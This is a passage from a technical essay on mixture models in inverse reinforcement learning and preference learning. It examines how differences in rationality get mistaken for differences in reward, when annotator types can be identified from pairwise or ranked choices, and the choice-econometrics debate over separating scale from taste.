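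A second type also needs two more weights. A Bayesian model averages the likelihood over all the values the prior allows, including poor ones, so extra weights lower the average unless they improve the fit enough to compensate. With a standard normal prior, this penalty is about 6 nats. The split is still favored by about 27 nats, or odds of hundreds of billions to one.

More questions per person favor the split, because the gain is proportional to the number of questions, while the penalty for the grouping stays the same and the penalty for the extra weights grows only logarithmically. For this split, the gain equals the penalties at about a dozen questions of each kind. Adding people raises both the gain and the grouping penalty. With 50 careful and 50 noisy commuters, the expected gain is 236 nats and the grouping penalty is 70 nats.

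Lowering the concentration parameter does little to prevent extra types. Dividing it by ten adds only 2.3 nats to the penalty for a second type, so the parameter would have to be around one in a trillion to cancel an advantage of 27 nats. Bighashdel and colleagues found that values between 0.5 and 1 worked best in their experiments, and that higher values produced more types.

Limits on the weights reduce the gain. With a cap of 1, the gain falls to 17 nats, slightly less than the combined penalty of about 19, although doubling the number of questions would make it exceed the penalty. With the length fixed at 1, the gain is only about a quarter of a nat, so the Dirichlet process would leave all twenty in one type, with a ratio of 1.69. The two fixed-length types in the table appear only if the analyst sets the number of types to two, as in EM clustering. In this example, fixing the length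 removes the false type but distorts the trade-off.

### What the DPM-BIRL experiments varied

Choi and Kim compared DPM-BIRL with EM clustering in three settings and, in the first two, also with Bayesian IRL run separately on each trajectory. Their main measure was the expected value difference (EVD), which is how much true reward a demonstrator would lose by following the best policy for the inferred reward. They also measured how well the inferred types matched the true ones.

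In the first setting, an agent moved around a grid of 64 cells divided into 16 square regions, and one move in five went in a random direction. Choi and Kim created three reward functions at a time. In each function, every region had a 20% chance of a non-zero weight, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They recorded trajectories of 40 steps and repeated the experiment on ten random instances. With few trajectories per reward, neither DPM-BIRL nor EM did much better than fitting each trajectory separately. With more, both did better than separate fitting, and DPM-BIRL had lower EVD and better clusters than EM, whether EM was allowed up to three, six or nine types.

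The second setting was a simulated three-lane highway with three drivers. One liked to drive fast in the left lane without collisions, one liked to do the same in the right lane, and one liked to drive more slowly and hit other cars. Each supplied three trajectories of 40 steps. The table gives averages over ten data sets. The F-score measures agreement with the true grouping and is 1 for a perfect match.

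| Method | EVD | F-score | Number of types | EVD on new trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Bayesian IRL | 0.52 | – | – | 0.41 |
| EM, up to 3 types | 4.53 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| EM, up to 6 types | 0.89 | 0.96 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| DPM-BIRL, uniform prior | 0.35 | 0.98 | 3.3 | 0.32 |
| DPM-BIRL, normal prior | 0.36 | 0.99 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

DPM-BIRL did very well here, finding on average only slightly more than the true three types. But neither of these experiments varied carefulness while holding the reward fixed. The demonstrators differed in what they wanted, and Choi and Kim assume throughout that every trajectory comes from an optimal policy. The high F-scores are evidence that the algorithm can separate different rewards, but the experiments didn't test whether it would assign a careful and a careless driver to the same type when they share a reward.

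EVD would be a poor measure for such a test. Every reward on a ray has the same best policy, so splitting the twenty commuters into types with weights (2.4, 1.2) and (0.6, 0.3) would give an EVD of zero. The mistake would show up in the number of types and the F-score.

The third setting was the video game *Mario Bros*. Four players supplied three trajectories each. An expert collected coins and killed enemies, a coin collector avoided killing, an enemy killer avoided coins, and a fast player avoided both. DPM-BIRL returned five types. It put one of the coin collector's trajectories with the expert's, which Choi and Kim count as its only error. It also divided the enemy killer's three trajectories between two types. EM never used more than three types, even when it could use eight and after 100 restarts.

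The two types for the enemy killer both have a weight of 1.00 on killing enemies, but their weights on coins are −1.00 and −0.42. When Choi and Kim planned with each reward on 20 random levels, the first killed 2.80 enemies and collected 7.55 coins on average, and the second killed 1.90 and collected 7.85. These results could mean that the player changed aims or played one game less well, that the levels differed, or that the sampler produced a stray type by chance. The shared η in the likelihood above is not directly responsible, because Choi and Kim had only a simulator of the game and inferred the rewards with a different method, relative entropy IRL.

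Eight of the ten reported weights on killing enemies and collecting coins are exactly 1.00 or −1.00. A cap of 1 on the size of every weight would produce this pattern. If the weights were capped, the equal weights in the expert's type may not mean that the expert valued coins and kills equally, just as weights of (1, 1) did not mean that the careful commuters minded walking and riding equally.

Later experiments with similar algorithms leave the same gap. Bighashdel and colleagues varied the number of true rewards from one to six. Each reward assigns the values 5, 0 and −10 to three kinds of cell in a different order, so no two rewards differ only in scale. The design also did not make some demonstrators more careful than others.

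Rajasekaran and colleagues come closer to the issue, listing short attention spans among the causes of the inconsistency that they explain with several rewards. In one test, a simulated car drove 25 times in an aggressive style and 25 times in an evasive one. They expected two types and obtained five, with 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 demonstrations. The three small types matched neither style. Rajasekaran and colleagues attribute them to inconsistencies in the controller that steered the car, and consider the result useful because it kept odd demonstrations away from the two main rewards. This use of the algorithm is reasonable as long as nobody treats the small types' rewards as things a driver wanted. They also suggest applying the method to experts with different levels of performance, where that mistake would be easy to make.

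*TRAIL-IRL* (2026) varies reward and temperature separately, simulating demonstrators at several temperatures for each reward. When it fits a mixture whose components differ only in reward, it allows one component for every combination of reward and temperature and estimates a separate reward for each. To score the result, it has to match the fitted rewards to several copies of each true reward.

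### Over-counting in other mixture models

Statisticians have studied how many groups mixture models find in many other kinds of data. Their results help distinguish false types caused by assuming a shared temperature from extra types that a Dirichlet process would produce anyway.

A Dirichlet process can find too many groups even when its model of each group is correct. Miller and Harrison apply one to data from a single normal distribution, using normal components with the right variance. As the data grow, the posterior probability that there is only one group falls to zero. This happens because there are so many ways to split off a few points. With α = 1 and n points, separating one particular point has prior odds of 1/(n − 1) relative to keeping all the points together, but there are n points to choose from, so the combined odds are about 1. Splits that separate k points have combined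 odds of about 1/k. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, and the likelihood doesn't penalise these splits enough to compensate. Their companion paper, *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), extends the result to many other models, including essentially all families of discrete distributions, the kind used for yes/no answers and choices of action.

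The extra groups in this case are tiny. *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, 2026) covers continuous data from K true groups, with a correct model of the noise. The number of groups found grows with the logarithm of the sample size, but the share of the data outside the K largest groups shrinks towards zero. A stray type with one or two members may therefore mean very little. The noisy commuters' type, by contrast, contains half the people and will still contain half however many more take the survey.

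*Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (2022) finds that putting a prior on the concentration parameter, instead of fixing it, can correct the over-counting. The posterior then gives more weight to smaller numbers of groups and, under suitable conditions, converges to the right number. This would not merge the two groups of commuters, because the likelihood supports separating them.

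A wrong model of the groups causes more serious trouble. *Consistency of Graphical Model-based Clustering* (2024) describes a result by Miller and Dunson, who showed that a mixture of symmetric normal distributions finds too many groups when the true groups are skewed, because fitting one skewed group takes several symmetric components. They raise the likelihood to a power below 1 to make the model less sensitive to small misfits. For the twenty commuters, a power below about 0.4 would restore a single type. But it would also merge two groups with different trade-offs if separating them gained the same 47 nats, so this method does not separate differences in carefulness from differences in wants.

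Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, prove a stronger result for mixtures with a finite but unknown number of components. If the true distribution is not a finite mixture of the assumed components, but such mixtures can approximate it arbitrarily closely, then the posterior probability of any particular number of components tends to zero as data accumulate, and the model keeps adding components. In their simulations, changing the source of 1% of the data started this growth. They also fitted a mixture of normal distributions to gene activity in mouse brain cells. With 100 cells, the estimated number of components matched the accepted number of cell types, but the estimate kept rising as they used more of the 3,008 available cells.

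The theorem doesn't apply to the twenty commuters with unlimited weights, because their answers come from a mixture of two Boltzmann components with η = 1, one with weights (2.4, 1.2) and the other with (0.6, 0.3). The Dirichlet process correctly finds two large groups, since there are two effective rewards. It is a mistake to then conclude that the commuters have two different sets of wants.

People's carefulness presumably varies by degrees. If β varied continuously, the effective rewards would fill a stretch of the ray, and no finite set of types would match them exactly. Adding types along the ray could then improve a mixture's fit as the data allowed finer distinctions. The theorem makes this plausible but does not prove it. Cai and colleagues only conjecture that their result extends to Dirichlet processes. A survey with a fixed list of yes/no questions also violates one of the theorem's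 conditions, because it has a finite number of possible answer sheets.

The closest parallel to a longer survey comes from Iwashige, Wakayama and colleagues (2025), in *On Misspecified Error Distributions in Bayesian Functional Clustering*. They group a fixed number of curves and study the effect of measuring each curve at more points. Errors at neighbouring points tend to be correlated, but analysts usually assume they are independent. Iwashige and colleagues prove that, under conditions on how smooth the curves and errors are, this assumption makes the sampler more prone to start new groups as the number of points per curve grows, just as more questions per commuter strengthen the case for a false type.

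They then simulated 80 curves from two true groups, with 8 to 64 points per curve. Whenever the errors were correlated, a Dirichlet process that assumed independence found far too many groups. Replacing it with a Pitman–Yor process, a more flexible prior on groupings, did not help. When the model accounted for the correlation, the ordinary Dirichlet process found close to two groups. In a mixture of Boltzmann demonstrators, the equivalent fix is to let η vary and keep the same prior on groupings.

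## What a mixture over reward and temperature pairs can separate

Giving each type its own rationality level as well as its own reward looks like the natural repair for DPM-BIRL's false types. On its own, it does not help. A Boltzmann demonstrator's choices depend only on the effective reward, so a mixture over pairs (r_k, β_k) satisfies

Σ_k ρ_k P(data | r_k, β_k) = Σ_k ρ_k P(data | β_k r_k, 1)

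On the right, everyone has a β of 1 and type k has the reward β_k r_k. If nothing limits the size of the rewards, a one-temperature mixture can already use these rewards. Giving each type its own β then adds K parameters but no new distribution of choices, so it doesn't improve the fit.

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) fits a one-temperature mixture of this kind to pairwise comparisons of language model outputs. Each component has its own neural-network reward but no temperature of its own. Adding one would not improve the fit to the comparisons, and the likelihood allows two components to have rewards with the same direction that differ only in scale.

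β can change the results of a mixture only through the prior or through a normalisation that limits the rewards. The analyst's choice of these determines whether a careful person and a careless person who want the same things are assigned to the same type.

### Three models of the same commuters

The twenty surveyed commuters all mind walking twice as much as riding, so a good model should put them in one type, even though the effective weights are (2.4, 1.2) for the careful commuters and (0.6, 0.3) for the noisy ones.

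The simplest option is a pair model, which keeps the Dirichlet process and draws both a reward and a β for each new type, without restricting either. Multiplying each type's reward by its β gives a Dirichlet process over effective rewards with the same concentration parameter, so the pair model is DPM-BIRL with a different prior on the weights. Separating the careful commuters from the noisy ones still improves the fit by about 47 nats, far more than the prior's penalty for the split, so the false type remains.

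The pair model must also divide each effective reward into a reward and a β, and only the prior determines this division. Suppose the two weights and log β all have standard normal priors. The most probable division (by prior density in the weights and log β) gives the careful type a β of 2.7 and weights of (0.89, 0.45), and the noisy type a β of 1.3 and weights of (0.46, 0.23). The effective rewards differ by a factor of 4, which the model splits into roughly a factor of 2 in carefulness and a factor of 2 in strength of desire. If the analyst reduces the prior standard deviation of log β to 0.1 and keeps the commuters' answers the same, the two values of β become 1.07 and 1.00, and nearly all of the difference becomes strength of desire.

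When the weights are capped, giving each type its own β does improve the fit, because the effective weights can then exceed the cap. This can make the grouping worse. The twenty commuters narrowly stayed in one type with a cap of 1 and a shared β, but if each type has its own β, the careful type's effective weights can reach (2.4, 1.2), which restores the full 47 nats and brings back the false type.

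A normalised model removes the arbitrary division by giving every reward vector length 1. Each type then has a direction d_k and a rationality level β_k. The best-fitting types share the direction (0.89, 0.45), but the careful type has a β of 2.68 and the noisy type has a β of 0.67. Giving each type its own β corrects the distorted trade-offs that fixed-length weights produced under a shared β. But it also restores the gain from splitting, which the fixed length had reduced to about a quarter of a nat, so the Dirichlet process again returns two types.

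In a normalised model, the analyst can at least see that the two types have similar directions and merge them by hand. With ten commuters of each type, the standard error of the direction is about 3 degrees for the careful type and 10 degrees for the noisy one, so the two estimates could easily differ by 10 degrees even when the true directions are identical. The model never merges the types itself, because it draws each type's direction separately from a continuous prior, so the probability that two types have exactly the same direction is zero.

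The remaining option is a two-layer model, in which a type consists of a direction alone and every person has their own β. If person i belongs to type k, their effective reward is β_i d_k. A type is now a ray from the origin in the space of effective rewards, instead of a single point. One type with direction (0.89, 0.45) fits all twenty commuters, with β near 2.68 for the careful ten and near 0.67 for the others. Splitting them by carefulness would no longer improve the fit beyond chance variation in the answers, and the prior on groupings still penalises the split, so the model keeps them together. It could still produce a stray type with one or two members, as any Dirichlet process mixture can.

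Only the two-layer model puts careful and noisy holders of the same reward in one type, and it does so by definition. We cannot tell from the data whether two groups on the same ray are one type with two levels of β or two types that happen to agree on every trade-off. If β can take only a few values, the two-layer model is the scale-adjusted latent class model of choice econometrics. Hess and Train (2017) point out in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* that this model is a restricted form of an ordinary mixture with one class for every combination of direction and scale. An ordinary mixture with enough types can therefore always fit at least as well, but the two-layer model is useful because its types correspond to trade-offs.

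This works only if every β is positive. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) points out that, even with one shared reward, the sign ambiguity can produce policies that pursue opposite goals. In a two-layer mixture, allowing negative β would extend each ray into a line through the origin. Annotators who prefer long answers (β = 1) could then share a type with annotators who prefer short ones (β = −1).

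### Sampling from the two-layer model

A sampler for the two-layer model can follow the same pattern as DPM-BIRL, with an additional step for each person's β. Suppose that people make pairwise comparisons and that g(β) is the prior distribution of β across people. Each pass starts by updating everyone's type. Person i joins existing type k with probability proportional to

n_k × ∫ P(data_i | d_k, β) g(β) dβ

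where n_k is the number of other people in the type. For a new type, the sampler replaces n_k with the concentration parameter and d_k with a direction drawn from the prior. The integral averages over all the values of β that the person might have. If the sampler instead kept β at the value that suited the person's current type, it would often reject a move to a better type merely because that type needed a different β. There is only one β per person, so a grid of a few dozen values is enough to compute the integral.

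The next step draws a β for each person, given their type. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use a technique called Pólya–Gamma augmentation that makes this easy. It introduces an auxiliary random number ω for every comparison, chosen so that, given the ω's, the log-likelihood is a quadratic function of β. Shejole and colleagues use the technique in an EM algorithm with one shared reward, but it also works in a sampler. Let u_q be the reward of the option that the person chose in comparison q minus the reward of the other option, both computed with the direction d_k. If g is a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², cut off below zero, then the new β_i comes from a normal distribution, also cut off below zero, with

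variance V = 1 / (1/s² + Σ_q ω_q u_q²) and mean V × (m/s² + ½ Σ_q u_q)

Consistently choosing the better option raises Σ u_q and therefore β.

The sampler then updates each type's direction, d_k. It proposes a small random rotation and accepts or rejects it by comparing how well the old and new directions explain the members' choices, given each member's β. Careful members influence this comparison more than very noisy ones. Finally, the sampler updates m and s from the current values of β and starts another pass.

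When choices have later consequences, as on a road network, d_k and β_i enter the likelihood through β_i Q*(s, a; d_k). The algorithm solves the planning problem only once for each proposed direction, because positive homogeneity gives the values for every β. The maximum causal entropy model needs a new solution for each β, because β also changes the demonstrator's plans. With more than two actions per state, the normal draw for β no longer applies directly, but the same grid of values can replace it.

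### Comparing β within and between types

Even in a two-layer model, the data do not determine the length of d_k for any type, because changes in the members' values of β can offset any change in that length. Shejole and colleagues face the same problem with one reward and solve it by fixing the reward's root-mean-square size at 1. A mixture of K types needs one such convention for each type.

These conventions do not affect comparisons between people in the same type. A careful commuter's β is four times a noisy commuter's whether the shared direction is scaled to length 1, length 10 or a largest weight of 1, because the scaling constant cancels in the ratio. With limited data, the estimated ratio is uncertain. Even if the direction is known exactly, 60 answers leave a standard error of about 0.38 on a noisy commuter's β of 0.67, and about 0.59 on a careful commuter's 2.68.

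Calling this ratio a difference in carefulness also assumes that everyone in the type wants the same things equally strongly, which their choices cannot confirm. Similarly, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does not treat a fitted scale as a measure of annotation noise, because disagreement can also come from an underspecified task or legitimate differences in preferences.

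The constants do not cancel between types, and the order can change. Suppose one group has effective rewards of (2, 2) for savings in walking and riding, and another has (2.5, 0).

| Convention | β of the (2, 2) group | β of the (2.5, 0) group | Apparently more careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward vector has length 1 | 2.83 | 2.50 | First group |
| Largest weight is 1 | 2.00 | 2.50 | Second group |

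A change of units can have the same effect. If each weight stands for ten minutes saved, and the analyst instead counts riding in units of five minutes, the first group's effective reward becomes (2, 1), which has length 2.24. The second group then appears more careful even when the vectors have length 1.

The answers do not settle which group answers more carefully either, because which group makes fewer mistakes depends on the questions. When a question is only about walking, the first group picks the better option 88% of the time and the second group 92%. When one option saves both walking and riding, the figures are 98% and 92%. When a question is only about riding, the second group splits evenly because it is indifferent to riding, so the split is not evidence of how carefully it answers.

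In the two-layer model, the choice of convention can affect the results if all types share a single prior g, because a shared prior treats values of β as comparable between types. The effect is largest for people who have given few answers, because their type assignments depend heavily on the prior. Giving each type its own mean and spread for β avoids the problem if the priors on these parameters do not favour a particular scale, since the parameters can then adjust to any rescaling of the direction. However, small types may have too few members to estimate them.

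### How much one person reveals about their type

People with very low β reveal almost nothing about which type they belong to. With two features, a direction can be written as an angle θ. A yes/no question with feature difference x has an effective reward gap of β d(θ) · x, which changes by β d′(θ) · x for each radian that the direction turns. Fisher information measures how much an answer tells us about a parameter. For a Boltzmann choice between two options, the information about the gap is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes. The information about the direction is therefore

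I(θ) = β² p(1 − p) (d′(θ) · x)²

When β is small, p(1 − p) is close to 1/4, so halving β cuts the information to about a quarter, and at β = 0 there is none. When β is very large, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than β² grows, so nearly perfect choices are uninformative too. If the two options are equally good under d, p stays at one half and this loss does not occur. For any other question, the information is greatest when the person picks the better option about 92% of the time.

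The formula assumes β is known. When β has to be estimated too, the 60 answers from one commuter give the direction with a standard error of about 10 degrees if the commuter is careful and about 32 degrees if the commuter is noisy.

Suppose we add a second type that minds riding twice as much as walking, so that its direction is 37 degrees from the original type's. A commuter of the original type answers in exactly the expected proportions, and we pair each type's direction with the β that best fits those answers. If the commuter is careful, 60 answers favour the correct type by about 4.7 nats, or 113 to one. If the commuter is noisy, 60 answers favour it by only about 0.6 nats, or 1.8 to one, and it would take about 490 answers to provide as much evidence as the careful commuter's 60.

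If 80% of the population belongs to the second type, these odds lead to very different assignments. The careful commuter has a 97% probability of belonging to the correct type, but the noisy one has only a 31% probability and is assigned to the wrong type. For someone five times noisier still, the probability is 20%, the same as the correct type's share of the population. Their assignment depends almost entirely on the population shares, so an analyst should not report it as a finding about what they want.

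### When several choices per person are necessary

The calculations so far assume that the analyst knows which answers came from the same person. Preference data for language models often lack this information, or contain only one comparison from each annotator. In either case, the analyst may be unable to recover even the effective rewards in the mixture.

In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) state that pairwise comparisons cannot identify annotator types and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. They credit this result to "Qin et al.", but the paper they list is *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025). That paper's negative result is narrower than the survey suggests. It covers only the case where each person makes one binary comparison, and in that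 case it holds for any number of people.

The proof is a short counterexample. Suppose half of the population has effective weights w and the other half has −w. If an option has an effective advantage u for the first half, the overall probability of choosing it is

½ × 1/(1 + exp(−u)) + ½ × 1/(1 + exp(u)) = ½

This is true for every question and every w. Two groups of careful people who want opposite things therefore produce the same anonymous answers as a population that chooses at random. If only 10% of people have weights w and 10% have −w, replacing all of them with random choosers still leaves every comparison probability unchanged. Knowing in advance that nobody wants a longer walk or ride would rule out this counterexample for the commuters, but such knowledge is rarer for preferences about text.

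The average reward across people cannot be recovered either, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains. Suppose 70% of people choose A over B with probability 70%, and the rest choose A with probability 3.3%. Overall, people choose A and B equally often, as they would if everyone were indifferent. But the average effective reward gap is −0.42 in the mixed population and zero in the indifferent one.

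*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows how a second answer from the same person can help measure lasting disagreement between people. A choice of A is coded as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and m is a person's average answer to one particular question. If two answers from the same person are independent once m is fixed, their covariance across the population equals the variance of m, which measures lasting disagreement. The covariance is 0.64 when half of the population chooses A 90% of the time and the other half chooses it 10% of the time, and zero when everyone chooses at random. People who remember and repeat their first answer would violate the independence assumption and make disagreement look more persistent than it is.

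Asking people the same question repeatedly cannot show whether lasting differences in their answers come from different preferences or different levels of care. The twenty commuters all have the same trade-off, but the covariance between repeated answers to a walking question is about 0.07 because the careful ones say yes more often. To recover reward directions, the analyst needs each person's answers to several different questions.

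Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied binary questions identify a person's effective weights. The log-odds of each answer equal the effective weights multiplied by the difference in features, so questions that cover every feature give a system of linear equations with one solution. This requires knowing the person's answer probabilities, and single answers give only a rough estimate of them. It also requires at least as many questions as features, which is impractical for a reward model with thousands of features. A mixture can need fewer answers from each person because it pools the answers of everyone in a type.

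### Choices among three or more options

A single choice from each person can be enough if there are at least three options. Suppose options A, B and C have effective rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for one of the two opposed groups and the reverse for the other. Together the groups choose A 44% of the time, B 12% and C 44%, whereas random choosers would pick each option a third of the time. The disagreement shows in the low share for B, which few people in either group choose.

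Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem by Fox and colleagues (2012) that generalizes this result. With at least three options, the choice probabilities identify the whole distribution of weights across the population. The theorem requires that rewards be linear in known features, that these features vary freely around zero, and that the options shown to people be independent of what they want. The distribution's moments must also exist and not grow too quickly. Because the theorem has no separate temperature parameter, it identifies the distribution of effective rewards. An analyst can learn how many people lie along each ray and how far out they are, but not how much of that distance comes from the strength of their preferences and how much from how carefully they choose.

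Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated user made one choice, and the algorithm trained a separate language model for each type it inferred. Accuracy is how often the best of these models ranked the personality's preferred option first.

| Data | First opposed personality | Second opposed personality | Third personality |
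|---|---|---|---|
| One choice between two options | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| One choice among three options | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Plentiful data with known types | 76% | 77% | 71% |

A third option helped with the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but the results were still far worse than with known types. All the users had the same temperature, so the experiment did not test whether the algorithm would confuse temperature with reward.

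Rankings of three responses do not always identify a mixture when the reward has no known features. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses. Half of the population ranks them A, B, C, D and the other half ranks them B, A, D, C. If each person ranks only three responses, the data look the same as if half ranked them A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D. Both populations split evenly over A and B and over C and D, but no ranking of three contains both pairs, so the data do not show which preferences go together. More generally, the paper shows that a mixture of k types is not always identifiable from rankings of m responses when m is at most 2k − 1. Li and colleagues work around this by generating extra responses and placing them at the bottom of each ranking. This assumes that annotators would have ranked the extra responses last, and those responses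 did score below the originals in over 81% of cases.

Some positive results also hold for anonymous pairs, apart from rare exceptions. A model is strictly identifiable if the data determine every possible set of parameters, and generically identifiable if the exceptions have zero volume in the parameter space, so that a randomly chosen set is almost never an exception. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a mixture of two types is generically identifiable from anonymous pairwise comparisons of at least five items. Two equally large groups with opposite rewards are among the exceptions.

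The result needs five items because smaller sets have more unknowns than equations. Two types with n items have 2(n − 1) free reward differences and one unknown share, or 2n − 1 unknowns, and each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs gives one equation for its choice probability. Four items give seven unknowns and only six equations, while five items give nine unknowns and ten equations. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes the two-type result as filling a long-standing gap and says that many other cases remain open.

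Longer rankings can make more types identifiable. According to *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021), two types are generically identifiable from full rankings of six items, six types from rankings of eight, and 24 types from rankings of ten. Combining different kinds of questions also helps. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that, with four or more items, two types are identifiable from top-three lists, or from top-two lists together with pairwise comparisons.

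These results count effective rewards, so a careful group and a noisy group with the same wants count as two types. They also assume a small, fixed number of types, whereas β probably varies continuously between people. The theorem by Fox and colleagues allows continuous variation, but a whole distribution is hard to estimate from finite data with one choice per person. Collecting several varied choices from each person is therefore safer for a two-layer model. The table below assumes Boltzmann choices with positive β and no other information about how careful people are or what they want.

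| Possibilities to distinguish | Can choices distinguish them? |
|---|---|
| Two types with different trade-offs | Yes, with enough varied choices per person |
| Different effective rewards on the same ray | Yes, with enough varied choices per person |
| Different β within one type | Yes, as a ratio, if members share one reward of the same size |
| Different β in two types | No, because the order depends on the normalisation |
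| A high or low absolute β | No |
| Caring more and being more careful | No |
| Choosing at random and being indifferent | No |
| The possible types of a very noisy person | Barely, so the assignment follows the types' shares |
| Two equal, opposed groups and a population of random choosers | Not from one anonymous binary answer each, but yes from repeated answers or choices among three options |

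## What choice econometrics found when it tried to separate scale from taste

Choice econometricians infer what people want from the products, routes and treatments they choose, and they have argued about this ambiguity for more than thirty years. They model the value of an option as a part that depends on measured attributes, such as travel time and tolls, plus a random error that stands for everything else. If the errors are independent and follow an extreme value distribution, the result is the logit model, which gives the same choice probabilities as the Boltzmann model. Econometricians call β the scale. It is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the error, so a noisy person has a low scale. The weights on the attributes describe taste.

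Hess and Train define scale heterogeneity as variation across people in how strongly factors outside the model affect their choices, relative to the factors in it. The error therefore need not come from carelessness. A driver who carefully chooses scenic routes would look noisy to an analyst who recorded only travel time and tolls.

### Testing whether two groups share the same tastes

Analysts often fit the same logit model to two groups and find that one group's weights are all larger. Swait and Louviere pointed out in 1993 that noisier choices also produce smaller estimated weights, so this pattern is not evidence of different tastes. If the groups differ only in scale, plotting one set of weights against the other gives a straight line through the origin, apart from sampling error. The slope of that line is the ratio of the scales.

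Their test has two steps, each a likelihood-ratio test. Such a test doubles the gain in log-likelihood from adding parameters and checks whether the result is larger than chance would explain. Suppose the ten careful commuters from the survey answered at home and the ten noisy ones on a crowded platform, so the analyst knows each commuter's group.

The first step compares separate fits for the two groups, which have four weights in total, with a joint fit that has two shared weights and a multiplier for the platform group. The true effective weights, (2.4, 1.2) and (0.6, 0.3), are exactly proportional, so a joint fit with a multiplier near 1/4 is about as good as the separate fits, and the test will usually not reject equal tastes. The second step removes the multiplier, forcing the scales to be equal. This lowers the log-likelihood by about 47 nats. The test statistic is twice that, about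 94, which exceeds the 5% threshold of 3.84 for one parameter. The analyst concludes that the groups share their tastes but differ in scale.

If the first step rejects equal tastes, the second step has no clear meaning, because no single multiplier relates the two sets of weights. When the data are noisy, failing to reject equal tastes is fairly weak evidence for them. If the platform group minded walking and riding equally, and its weight vector had the same length as before, the test would fail to detect the difference nearly 60% of the time. Even exactly proportional weights would not prove that noise caused the difference in scale, since the platform group might care a quarter as much about everything.

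Sawtooth Software's *Statistical Testing*, a chapter in a textbook on choice surveys for market research, recommends the test for comparing groups the analyst knows in advance, such as men and women, different countries, or successive waves of a study. The dispute began when researchers looked for differences in scale between individuals, without any prior information about who was careful or careless.

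### The claim that most taste variation is scale variation

The usual model for differences between individuals is mixed logit, which draws each person's weights from a distribution across the population. Most applications use a normal distribution, and many assume that the weights are independent. From 1999 onwards, Louviere and colleagues argued that this described people poorly, and that much of the apparent variation in taste was variation in scale. Some of their evidence came from surveys designed so efficiently that they could fit a separate model to each respondent. The resulting weights were far from normally distributed, and across respondents they tended to be larger or smaller together.

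Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007) tested this claim in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*. Their scaled multinomial logit (S-MNL) gives everyone the same tastes w and lets only the scale β_i vary, so person i has effective weights β_i w. The scale is lognormally distributed with mean 1, and a parameter τ controls its spread. With ten attributes, a normal mixed logit uses 55 variances and covariances to describe how people differ, while S-MNL uses only τ.

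Their generalised multinomial logit (G-MNL) combines the two models. Person i's effective weights are

θ_i = β_i w + γ δ_i + (1 − γ) β_i δ_i

where w now holds the average tastes, δ_i is person i's own departure from them, drawn from a normal distribution, and γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, the formula becomes β_i (w + δ_i), and the scale multiplies all of a person's tastes. If γ is 1, it becomes β_i w + δ_i, and the scale multiplies only the average. Setting τ to zero gives mixed logit, and removing the variation in δ gives S-MNL.

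Fiebig and colleagues fitted all three models to ten surveys about medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards, and compared the fits using criteria that penalise extra parameters. A model with random scale scored best on the two criteria with the heavier penalties in every survey, G-MNL in seven and S-MNL in three. Under the Akaike criterion, which has a lighter penalty, mixed logit scored slightly better than the other models in the two charge card surveys.

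They also asked how much of the total improvement from modelling differences between people came from adding scale alone:

| Survey topic | Share of the improvement from scale alone |
|---|---|
| Mobile phones | 71% |
| Medical tests (three surveys) | 40–66% |
| Charge cards (two surveys) | 21–22% |
| Pizza delivery and holidays (four surveys) | 13–23% |

Fiebig and colleagues suggest that scale varies more when the options are hard to evaluate, though they describe this hypothesis as preliminary.

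One of the pizza surveys, in which 328 people each made 32 choices, shows where the better fit came from. Among the third of people whom mixed logit fitted best, 22 always chose the fresher ingredients and 18 always chose the lower price. For the third it fitted worst, mixed logit often did no better than a coin toss. G-MNL improved the fit for both groups and made little difference for the people in between. A normal distribution has thin tails, so it rarely produces people with very large weights, and it also rarely makes all of a person's weights small at once. G-MNL makes both more likely by multiplying the weights by a random scale.

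Fiebig and colleagues checked their method on 80 simulated data sets, half with random scale and half without. The Bayes criterion (BIC), one of the two criteria with heavier penalties, was correct about whether random scale was present in 68 of the 80. But all the data sets without random scale had normally distributed tastes, so the check did not cover equal scales combined with fat-tailed tastes, the alternative that critics of the method later raised.

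### Better fit from a more flexible distribution

In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose (2012) concluded that they cannot. Choices depend only on the product of scale and taste. A model that draws the two separately specifies a distribution for that product indirectly, while an ordinary mixed logit specifies it directly. If the two distributions are the same, the models are equivalent and must fit equally well. A model with random scale can therefore fit better only if its distribution is different, and it may do so simply because that distribution has a more suitable shape, so a better fit cannot show that people differ in scale.

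Fiebig and colleagues had accepted part of this. They described the random-scale and random-taste models as different ways of specifying how the weights vary, and acknowledged that differences in scale are observationally equivalent to proportional differences in the weights. Hess and Rose argue that this is the only correct way to interpret the results, whereas other users of G-MNL had reported separate estimates of scale and taste variation.

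They illustrate the argument with a 2004 Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. A model with the same weights for everyone has a log-likelihood of −11,379. Adding random scale alone (S-MNL) raises it to −10,257, a large improvement for one parameter, and cuts the estimated value of an hour's travel time from 38 kroner to under 9. Because people can differ only in scale under S-MNL, the improvement is not evidence that scale varies.

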